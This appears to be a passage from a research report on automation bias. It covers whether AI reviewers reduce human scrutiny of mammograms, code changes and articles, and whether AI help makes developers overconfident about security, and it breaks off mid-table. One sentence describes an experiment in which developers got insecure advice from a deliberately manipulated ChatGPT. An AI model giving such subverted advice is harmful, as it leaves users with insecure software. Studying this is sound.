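| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but they still rated more than half of those mammograms wrongly. The study compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so it does not show how many of those mammograms they would have rated wrongly anyway. The AI was also simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases. Still, a suggested rating is closer to an approval than a red mark on a circuit board is, in that it gives a verdict on the whole case.

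*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience also helped when the AI's mistakes were false alarms. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). For healthy scans that the AI had marked, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% without the AI to 23% with it among inexperienced readers, and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers. It stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

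Not every study finds that experience helps. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, found that radiologists followed the AI's suggestions closely, but their average error did not differ significantly with their experience of reading mammograms or using such tools. Attempts to shape their attitude to AI beforehand made no significant difference either. In a simulation that Aviation Today describes, nearly all the airline pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though they later said that the warning alone would not be enough reason to do so.

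People can also recognise a problem and still go along with the machine. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw AI estimates of cancer risk that were sometimes wrong. The wrong estimates did not significantly reduce how often trainees chose the right BI-RADS category, but they reduced how often trainees chose the right next step for the patient. In 19.4% of the cases that trainees had categorised correctly, they changed the next step to match the AI's wrong estimate. An engineer might similarly notice a fault in a change but dismiss it as minor because an AI reviewer had approved the change.

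### Why people miss what the machine missed

Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one may operate at once. Alberdi et al. (2009) discuss why people overlook what an alerting tool has not flagged. They give the example of an experienced radar operator who would have seen a target unaided but misses it because the computer did not highlight it. The experiments can rule out some simple explanations but rarely isolate a single cause.

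People may search less because they learn to trust a machine after seeing it get things right many times. This fits the document-checking experiment, where only a reliable first checker led people to miss more, and the flight simulation, where the loss appeared after about 20 minutes. But Skitka's students missed events even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. Cymek and colleagues expected the students who followed the robot to reduce their effort faster than the others as its record grew, but found no significant sign of this. Trust may affect how closely people look without changing how long they spend or what they say about the machine.

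**Diluted responsibility.** A person who shares a task may feel less need to do it well. Skitka found that students who agreed more strongly that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to miss more events (a correlation of 0.44). Believing that the aid made them more accurate had the same correlation with missed events, so the result does not separate responsibility from trust. The students also answered after the task, so they may have been explaining their own mistakes. If sharing the task were enough to reduce effort, second inspectors should have searched less even when they could not see their partner's results. Neither Cymek's 2024 study nor the chemical experiment found this.

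Researchers have shown with airport baggage and breast screening that people find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. A good first inspector makes the remaining defects rarer. Students who worked alone on the circuit boards had 96 defects to find, while those who followed the robot had only five unmarked ones, all in the last quarter of the session. The students who followed the robot may have stopped expecting to find anything, whatever they thought of it. To test this, researchers would need a third group that searched alone through boards with only five defects. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the related concern that when AI sorts scans by their likelihood of cancer, radiologists' judgement may shift without their noticing as cancer becomes more or less common among the scans they read.

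Rarity is probably a weaker cause at the example company, where 16% of approved changes are still defective, than in breast screening, where about 3 to 5 women in 1,000 have cancer. A buyer with a very good supplier and a very good AI reviewer would be closer to the screening case.

When a machine marks a possible defect, people may examine that spot and skim the rest. The circuit-board experiment cannot test this, because the researchers report time and area only for whole boards. In 2024, Cymek expected visible marks to have this effect, but found no significant fall in the number of targets that second inspectors detected. People can also miss more without marks, as students did when Skitka's aid did not report events. This effect of marks therefore matters most when an AI reviewer comments on a few lines of a change, and least when it approves the change without comment.

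The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* describes automation complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. It concludes that both depend on the person, the situation and the machine together, which may be why they are large in some experiments and absent in others. Modern AI may add another cause, because a fluent, confident explanation can make a result seem better founded than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

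## Does AI review reduce human scrutiny of code and other professional work?

AI review probably reduces human scrutiny in some settings, but the evidence is less direct than for older machines. In one experiment, professional developers who started from a real AI review found few defects that the AI had not listed, though their finished reviews were no worse than reviews written without it. In companies and open-source projects that have adopted AI, people now comment on a smaller share of the code. They also have far more code to review, so AI review may not be the main cause of the drop.

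### Developers who started from an AI review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers, 28 of them working professionally, to review small programs in Java or Python. The researchers had planted 48 defects across 12 programs. Some were logic errors, but about 70% were problems such as duplicated code, which make software harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it.

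The developers worked under three conditions, and the analysis covers 24 reviews from each. In the first, they reviewed the program without help. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted defect. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers that a machine had produced it.

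| Result | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT reported. ChatGPT's reviews already named 42% of the planted defects and the developers' final reviews contained 50%, so the developers added very little. The unaided group found half of the defects. If the developers using ChatGPT had found the same share of the 58% that ChatGPT missed, their reviews would have contained about 71% of the defects. This estimate is rough because it mixes a mean with a median and because the defects that ChatGPT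 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

Developers who had an AI review commented mostly on the places it pointed to. On a Java program that converts numbers, three reviewers working without AI reported eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review reported only three such issues. A company that has two engineers review every change may therefore gain less from the second if both have read the same AI review.

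ChatGPT made the reviews longer mainly by adding minor points. Two developers from outside the study rated the severity of each issue from 1 to 3. The planted defects averaged 2.2, the extra issues that people found on their own averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's extra issues averaged 1.6. These averages are imprecise because the two raters often differed by a point. ChatGPT also missed some serious bugs, including a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

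The experiment does not show that AI review made the final result worse. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted defect was almost exactly zero. However, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about half the odds to about double, so a large loss or a large gain is still possible. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have had too few participants. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably leave fewer defects for people to find.

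Confidence and time spent did not differ significantly between the conditions, and time spent was also similar in the circuit-board experiment. The confidence scores are weak evidence about false assurance because developers rated their own reviews, not the programs.

The experiment also tested comments more than approvals. Only one of the 12 programs, a Python stopwatch, had no issues according to ChatGPT. One program is too few to show what developers do when an AI reviewer finds no issues.

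### Whether people trust code because an AI produced it

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, found no clear sign of one possible explanation, that people defer to anything that comes from an AI. Participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The researchers varied the code's complexity and labelled the revision as the work of either a person or an AI. Some of the revisions were wrong.

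Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either on its own or in combination with complexity. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers do worse on large changes. If large changes are also complex, the human and AI checks a buyer relies on may both be weakest on the same changes.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports a similar result. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, labeled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. The author's rank biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. Both experiments concern AI as a writer of code. Telling reviewers that an AI has already checked the code is different, because it gives them a reason to think that the checking is done.

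AI output can even make people check more. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised company trial in October and November 2024 in which an AI drafted code to address human reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see these drafts, and engineers' feedback suggested that they felt responsible for checking each one before accepting the change. The slowdown disappeared after the team collapsed the drafts on the reviewers' screens.

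People also scrutinise AI-written code in open-source projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Projects adopted 16.6% of the AI agents' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions.

These results are compatible with those of Tufano and colleagues, because people seem willing to examine what an AI shows them but less likely to search the rest.

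### A company that moved from human to AI review

The most detailed field evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The company gave the researchers its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

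Over this period, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests.

The number of pull requests also rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, so a falling share does not mean that people reviewed less. The table applies the published shares to a hypothetical company whose monthly changes rise from 100 to 310. The monthly counts are approximate calculations, not figures from the study.

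| Kind of review | Share before | Share after | Changes a month before | Changes a month after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| AI review | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before. The number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each one commented on about as many changes as in the past. The company's own records are consistent with this. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. But about nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review.

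### Did AI review cause the fall?

Workload could explain much of this pattern without any automation bias, because each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. A reviewer with time to study three changes a month will study three and either quickly approve the rest or leave them unreviewed, whether or not an AI has checked them.

Late in the study, the company also began to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. When a change skips human review under this process, the cause is company policy rather than inattention. He and colleagues describe the company-wide review figures but do not claim that AI review caused them.

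Reviewers were also no less careful with code because an AI had written it. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size. After the mandate, the AI-written ones were no less likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge. The researchers did not compare similar changes with and without an AI review, which is the comparison that matters most here.

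Even an approval without comments is ambiguous, because a person may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, especially if an AI has already pointed out the problems. Review bots wrote about half of all the comments in the company's data, so human reviewers probably had fewer obvious points left to make.

Workload and AI review can both explain a drop in human scrutiny. Without AI reviewers, the company might have had to hire more people to review code or merge fewer changes. AI review may therefore have reduced human scrutiny by making managers comfortable with less of it, even if no individual reviewer became less attentive. Whichever the cause, buyers get software containing some code that no person has examined.

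The company's delivery times fit this account. During 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took increasingly long, reaching about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. The delay fell in early 2026 because the company sent fewer changes through human review with written comments. Human review had not become faster. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more, compared with about 63 before the increase in volume.

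A company could separate the causes by adding an AI review to a random half of its code changes and measuring how many known defects its human reviewers find in each half. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a paper on AI-written pull requests, still lists controlled and field studies of automation bias among reviewers as future work.

### Whether more defects got through

The company saw no obvious fall in quality. Reverts, changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The researchers also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. Authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also more likely to open a new feature. The two increases differed by 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

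These measures would miss many defects. Developers revert a change only after someone notices the problem and traces it to that change, and they often repair a defect with a new edit instead. The revert rate can also fall only because the number of other changes grows. The study had no data on outages or customer complaints, and most of its records would not cover a defect that appears a year after delivery.

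However, the researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The extra fixes could have repaired new AI-written code or cleared a backlog of old bugs, but the researchers could not tell which without data from the company's issue tracker. They conclude that the evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out hidden problems.

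### Other companies and open-source projects

The effect of an AI reviewer may depend on the team. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied three software projects at Beko, a home appliance manufacturer, before and after they adopted an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Human reviewers wrote an average of 0.31 comments per pull request before the change and 0.28 after, a difference that was not statistically significant.

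The average combines opposite changes in individual projects. Human comments rose from 0.14 to 0.29 in one project, fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in another and barely moved in the third. The project where comments fell also closed its pull requests in about half the time, while the other two became slower. Less careful checking would produce fewer comments and faster closure, but so would simpler code changes, and the study had no comparison group without the tool. A Beko employee, one of 22 survey respondents, raised the concern that reviewers may assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it", but was describing what might happen rather than something they had seen.

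In open-source AI projects, human review comments have become sparser whether or not the code shows signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 across 224 organisations. The number of human comments per 1,000 changed lines fell to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the others. These figures cover only pull requests that a person had reviewed.

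Volume is again a likely reason. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code, or nearly three times as much. If total output grew similarly, the total number of comments would have stayed about the same or risen slightly. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different groups of contributors, but the pattern resembles what happened at the company He and colleagues studied.

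The share of pull requests that received any human review changed much less. It stayed at about 80% where there was no trace of AI and was typically about 8 percentage points lower where there was a trace, though this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit pull requests in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of this group's pull requests in early 2024 but less than 30% later. When the researchers followed the same active projects throughout, the later figure was about 40%.

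Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that AI had written the code but did not record whether an AI had reviewed it. They found that human attention per line has fallen, but they can't tell from their data whether AI approvals caused the decline.

### A team that made human review optional

Atomic Object's *Here’s What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* is one developer's account of a client team whose members could merge a code change without a colleague's review once an AI tool had approved it. To keep people involved, the team informally agreed that developers would still share their changes with each other, ask a person to review the riskier ones and invest more in automated tests.

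Most of these rules lasted only a few weeks. Developers stopped asking for human reviews, even on changes they had agreed were risky, and the investment in tests did not happen. The author blames outside pressure to deliver quickly. In the author's view, the AI tools were fairly good at finding bugs but didn't suggest better designs or point out that someone had already solved the same problem.

This is a single account with no count of defects, so it does not show that the software got worse. The author later found optional review more manageable in a smaller team that worked in one place. Still, the account describes a way for scrutiny to fall that an experiment on individual reviewers would miss. Once the AI approved a change, nobody had to read it, so scrutiny could fall without any reader trusting the AI too much. A buyer whose contractor promises human review "where needed" should expect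 similar pressure near a deadline.

### Articles, scientific papers and court filings

People who check claims in an article can also accept claims that an AI wrongly accepts, though many check the evidence themselves. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, gave 22 people an article about the film industry and the data behind it. They could ask an AI tool for a verdict on any claim, question an AI chatbot, browse the data or draw their own charts. The researchers had planted three true claims, two misleading ones and one that the data could not settle.

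| Type of claim | Verdicts compared | AI right | Participants right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Impossible to settle from the data | 5 | 0 | 3 |

Both did well on true claims and much worse on misleading ones. When they misjudged a misleading claim, they usually called it true. Most of the errors came from one claim, that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories, which was based on dramas having the highest average rating. That figure matches the data, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A buyer of a consultant's report would face the same problem if an AI reviewer confirmed the figures without questioning the argument.

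Participants rated their confidence in their verdicts at 6.35 out of 7 on average across all the claims they checked. But the study had no group without AI, so people might have misjudged the same claims on their own. Many participants did not simply accept the AI's answer. On 55 occasions, participants opened the chart tool after seeing the AI's verdict, and one stopped using the automatic check after it gave a wrong answer. Those who found charts difficult relied more on the AI, even though they trusted it less. If the same is true of buyers, those least able to check the work will depend most on the AI's approval.

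A few participants used one AI tool to check another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 experts judged AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One of these experts also used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to check what an AI reviewer had said about a paper's code. Another thought an AI reviewer seemed to be right but admitted not having read all of the code.

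These are isolated comments, and other comments in the same study describe a benefit. One expert said a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code where the AI found a problem. An AI reviewer can't reduce human scrutiny of work no one would have read, so its effect depends partly on how much people checked before.

In the 2025 case Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 because his briefs contained invented quotations from earlier cases. The lawyer said that he had drafted the briefs himself, used ChatGPT to improve the writing and then run the results through other AI tools to look for errors. He filed the revised briefs without reading them. He might have done so even without the AI checks, so the case does not prove that the checks made him careless. But anyone who looked up the quotations would have found that they were not in those cases,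 and the court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file.

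## Do people overrate work that an AI helped to write or approve?

Developers often overrate the security of code they wrote with an AI, but they also overrate code they wrote without one. In a 2022 experiment, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks than people without one, and were more confident that it was secure. Later experiments have not clearly confirmed either effect.

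People in these experiments answered questions about their own work, whereas a buyer judges someone else's. The idea that AI makes people overconfident combines three claims: AI help lowers the quality of the work, it makes the author more confident, and an AI's approval makes the buyer more confident. The 2022 experiment tested only the first two.

Higher confidence is sometimes justified. In the earlier example, once the AI reviewer had approved a change, the company had good reason to raise its confidence in it from 70% to 84%. An experiment that measures confidence but not quality cannot distinguish a justified rise from false assurance.

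### The 2022 experiment on AI-assisted code

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) asked 47 people to solve short programming tasks in which a careless answer would create a security flaw. Of these, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 worked without AI. Everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one of the six tasks because its wording was too vague, and judged the answers to the other five by hand. The table shows the share of answers with no security mistakes.

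| Task | With AI assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of the assisted answers and 7% of the unassisted answers allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters text that the database runs as a command. The assistant often wrote database commands that worked but allowed this attack.

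Some participants checked the assistant's code and still missed the security problem. One received a function for signing messages, fixed an error that stopped it running, wrote tests and submitted the answer once it passed them. The tests checked that the function worked but not that it was secure. On the folder task, people who wrote secure answers usually knew about the risk already or found it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with the assistant may have searched less. This would be a form of effort crowd-out, in which seeing the machine's answer reduces people's own checking.

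On every task, the assisted group rated its answers as more secure on average than the unassisted group did. This was true even on the C task, where nobody copied the assistant's output directly, partly because it often answered in the wrong programming language. Having an assistant may therefore make people more confident even when they don't use its code. With so few participants, though, the difference on any one task could be due to chance.

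Among participants who used the AI, those who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 for the insecure group and 1.5 for the secure group. This does not show that trust caused the mistakes, because people who know more about security may both distrust the AI and write better code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the AI's outputs, compared with 25% for those without it.

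Several of these comparisons rest on very few people. The unassisted group had only 14 participants, so each one accounts for 7 percentage points. The SQL injection result compares 12 of 33 assisted participants with one of 14 unassisted participants. People whose encryption was insecure rated its security 3.5 on average with the assistant and 2.0 without it, but the 2.0 average comes from two people. About 85% of participants were students.

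Perry and colleagues combined the five tasks, adjusted for the participants' backgrounds, and found that the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, though the p-value of 0.056 was just above the usual cutoff. When they analyzed each task separately in the same way, no effect of the assistant remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Simpler comparisons did show significant differences on individual tasks, which support the paper's claim that the assisted group wrote significantly less secure code. The experiment is reasonable evidence that an early assistant could lead inexperienced programmers to write insecure code, but weak evidence of how large the effect was.

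### Later experiments on code security

In another early experiment, Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect. They had 58 students write a program in C, and those with a Codex model wrote more correct code, with at most 10% more critical security bugs, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). This fits the mixed result on Perry and colleagues' C task. In a third study, by Asare and colleagues, 25 students and professionals worked on two problems in C. Their code was more secure with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot on the harder problem and about equally secure with or without it on the easier one.

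Mousavi and colleagues then ran an experiment with 44 professional developers. Each completed two Java tasks, one without AI and one with Copilot running OpenAI's GPT-4o. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox. Copilot made the work faster and raised the share of fully working Gmail programs from 45% to 91%.

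None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told the developers that they would assess security. For example, none of the solutions that encrypted the connection checked that the certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have impersonated the server. Copilot had no significant effect on the types of flaw in the code.

Few developers realised that their code was insecure. After each task, they rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. Across both tasks, they disagreed for 8 of the 44 solutions written without AI and 3 of the 44 written with Copilot. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may partly reflect whether the code worked. More than half of the Gmail programs written without AI did not work fully, which could have made the developers doubt their security too.

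The largest of these experiments found slightly more secure code with AI. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelance platform Upwork and asked them to build the login and link-saving functions of a small website. They were assigned to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The researchers gave each of the 138 working solutions one point for each of five common vulnerabilities it avoided.

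| Result | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities avoided, out of 5 (mean) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own rating of security, out of 7 (mean) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

In all three groups, almost every solution allowed forged requests, which a malicious website sends through the browser of a user who is logged in elsewhere. Gemini users did better mainly on password storage.

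The overall difference in security between the groups favoured AI but narrowly missed significance (p = 0.077). Perry and colleagues' combined result narrowly missed it in the other direction. The studies used different models, tasks and participants, so AI help may have lowered security in one and raised it in the other, or it may have had little effect in either. More experienced developers did write more secure code in Jost and colleagues' study, and that difference was significant.

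The Gemini users rated their code slightly higher than the developers without AI rated theirs, but their code also scored slightly higher. If both differences are real, AI help did not necessarily make them more overconfident. Developers in all three groups rated the security of their code at more than 5 out of 7, while their solutions avoided about two of the five vulnerabilities. A buyer who asks a contractor whether the code is secure will probably get too favourable an answer, whether or not the contractor used AI.

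### What the experiments say about current models

None of these experiments used a model from 2026, so they are weak evidence of how secure AI-assisted code is now. Newer models may introduce fewer flaws, but they can still copy existing ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents using models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Every agent wrote less secure code when similar code in the project was insecure than when it was secure. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average. Warning the agents about the existing code reduced the problem but did not remove it.

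If a contractor uses an AI agent to extend an old system with known security flaws, the buyer should therefore expect the agent to repeat some of them. But this study had no human participants, so it does not show whether a developer working alone would have copied the same flaws, or how secure a developer would think the result was.

Developers also write less of their own code than they did in 2022. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from any of the assistant's output, because participants had edited or rewritten the code. *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed real coding sessions and found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. Agents such as Claude Code asked the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns. A developer in that position is judging code they didn't write, much as a buyer does.

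*SWE-chat* also says, as a general finding, that developers with AI assistants write less secure code and feel more confident about it. The experiments by Mousavi and Jost and their colleagues support the claim that developers overrate the security of their code, with or without AI, but they do not support *SWE-chat*'s general claim.

### Stated distrust and reported checking

Developers commonly say they distrust AI suggestions and check them. For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. The professionals doubted the quality and security of AI suggestions but widely used AI for security-critical work, including writing code and looking for vulnerabilities. They said they checked its suggestions much as they would check a person's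 code.

This may accurately describe what the participants do, but the researchers did not observe them doing it. The participants were also more confident in their security skills than developers in earlier studies, so they may check more than most developers.

In Jost and colleagues' study, developers who used Gemini rated their trust in it to write secure code at just over 4 out of 7. Of them, 41 said they trusted its suggestions because they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources, and 24 said they checked because they did not trust it. But at least 93% of the solutions in each Gemini group were open to forged requests, and only four of the study's 159 participants, including those without AI, mentioned doing anything to prevent them.

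These developers may not have exaggerated how much they checked. A person can examine every line and still miss a flaw they have never heard of. One Gemini user said they trusted the code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure.

People who know about a risk don't always act on it. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched them write security-sensitive code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them included security requirements in their first request to the AI, even when they had just described the relevant risks in the interview. They also trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree. The study had no group working without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused this, but it is a good reason not to treat a developer's stated caution as evidence that they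 checked the code.

Bappy and colleagues also describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received insecure suggestions from a manipulated version of ChatGPT. Many of them trusted suggestions such as using MD5, an outdated way to protect passwords, without checking them properly. Developers used less of the insecure code when the researchers prompted them to consider security.

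Research on other AI tools has a similar gap between attitudes and behaviour. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of people who receive wrong information from AI while doing a task. They distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few directly measured doubt or checking. A buyer who says they doubt everything an AI tells them may still rely on its approval, because doubt has no effect unless it leads them to check the work or change their decision.

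### Whether an approval makes a buyer more confident

Only indirect evidence supports the claim that an AI's approval makes buyers more confident, because none of the experiments described here gave buyers the same piece of work and told only some of them that an AI had approved it.

Some of the evidence comes from research on certification labels. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined using fictional AI systems, such as one that screened their job application. Some participants saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. The third experiment, with 846 participants, included an explanation that a panel of experts had verified the system against set criteria.

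The label raised trust in the system's competence in all three experiments. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by about 1 point in the first experiment (128 participants), about 2 points in the second (232 participants), and about 0.8 points in the third. In the third experiment, the label's effect did not differ significantly between high-stakes uses, such as screening job applications, and low-stakes ones, such as recommending music. Participants also became more willing to use the labelled systems.

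A label that named seven principles of trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did, although it gave no evidence of how well the system met them. A buyer might also trust an approval more if it lists "security, performance and reliability", even if the reviewer examined each only briefly.

People who had seen a labelled system also trusted an unlabelled one less. The researchers had explicitly stated that the unlabelled system had no certificate, which may have made it look worse. If AI approvals have the same effect, a buyer who is used to them could become suspicious of work without one, even if a person has checked it carefully.

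These experiments differ from the case of an AI approving a contractor's code. The label implied that experts had checked an AI system, whereas a buyer relying on an AI reviewer has only the AI's verdict on someone's work, and may give it less weight than the experts'. Participants imagined a situation, with no money at risk and no product to inspect. The experiments measured trust and intentions, so they do not show whether a label makes people check less. Because the AI systems were fictional, there was no way to tell how much trust they deserved.

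In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers, spend about 15 minutes with a tool that helps write reviews of scientific literature. The tool requires a person to confirm its output at several stages. Participants then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two rated their trust 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 rated it 1 or 2.

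According to their own answers, about a third of the participants were willing to trust unchecked summaries after a very short trial, though some of them might still check a report that mattered to them. The tool wrote the summaries itself, so the study concerns trust in an AI author rather than an AI reviewer. It is most relevant to buyers who require a person to confirm an AI reviewer's verdict, because that person may confirm it without checking the work.

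The indirect evidence is mixed. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, AI reviews did not significantly change developers' confidence. How an AI presents its verdict may matter as much as the verdict. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made an AI's answers seem better, led people to ask fewer follow-up questions and increased their reliance on wrong answers. When the AI cited sources, people relied less on its wrong answers. An approval with a fluent explanation might therefore convince a buyer without making the work easier to check.

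Some of the developers whom Bappy and colleagues studied ask the AI whether any security concerns remain in their code. Mousavi and colleagues tested a similar request by going back to 38 of their participants' Copilot sessions and asking Copilot to apply security best practices to the code it had helped write. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 encrypted connections that used an insecure or unspecified version of the encryption standard. It fixed the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases and recommended the check in 45% of the rest.

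When Copilot reviewed the Gmail programs, it never mentioned three security flaws that were present in every solution. A developer could have followed all of its advice, received no further warnings and concluded that the program was secure. The review would have improved the code in some respects and justified somewhat more confidence in it. But because Copilot never detected those three flaws, the lack of warnings was no evidence that they were absent. A current model would probably find more of them than GPT-4o did.

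Researchers could test the effect on buyers directly by giving them identical work with known defects and telling a random half that an AI had approved it. They would need to record how confident each buyer was in the work, how closely they inspected it and which defects they found. They would then need to compare the rise in confidence with the rise that the reviewer's detection and false alarm rates justify.

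## When does adding an AI reviewer let more defects through?

Adding an AI reviewer lets more defects through when the defects it causes a person to overlook outnumber the defects it finds that the person would have missed alone. The overlooked defects counted here are those that the AI also misses and that the person would have found without it.

Three rates decide which is larger. Let r be the AI reviewer's detection rate, h the share of all defects that a person finds when checking alone, and h' the share of the AI's misses that a person finds when checking after it. The AI finds a share r of the defects and leaves 1 − r, and the person then finds a share h' of what is left:

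Joint detection rate = r + (1 − r)h'

The combination is worse than a person alone if this rate is below h, which happens when:

r < (h − h') / (1 − h')

If people find the defects the AI misses as reliably as they find defects in general, h' equals h and the right-hand side is zero, so any AI reviewer that finds something helps. The further h' falls below h, the better the AI has to be to help.

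Figures from the circuit-board experiment illustrate the threshold. Students working alone found about 4.2 of the five defects that the robot missed, and students working after the robot found about 3.3, so h is 0.84 and h' is 0.66. The threshold is 0.18/0.34, or about 53%. Adding an AI reviewer that finds less than 53% of defects would leave the buyer with more defects than having a person review the work alone.

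The next table applies these rates to the example company, which receives 30 defective changes a month. It assumes the contractor fixes every defect the AI or the engineer finds.

| Who checks the changes | Defects left if the AI finds 60% | Defects left if the AI finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 4.8 | 4.8 |
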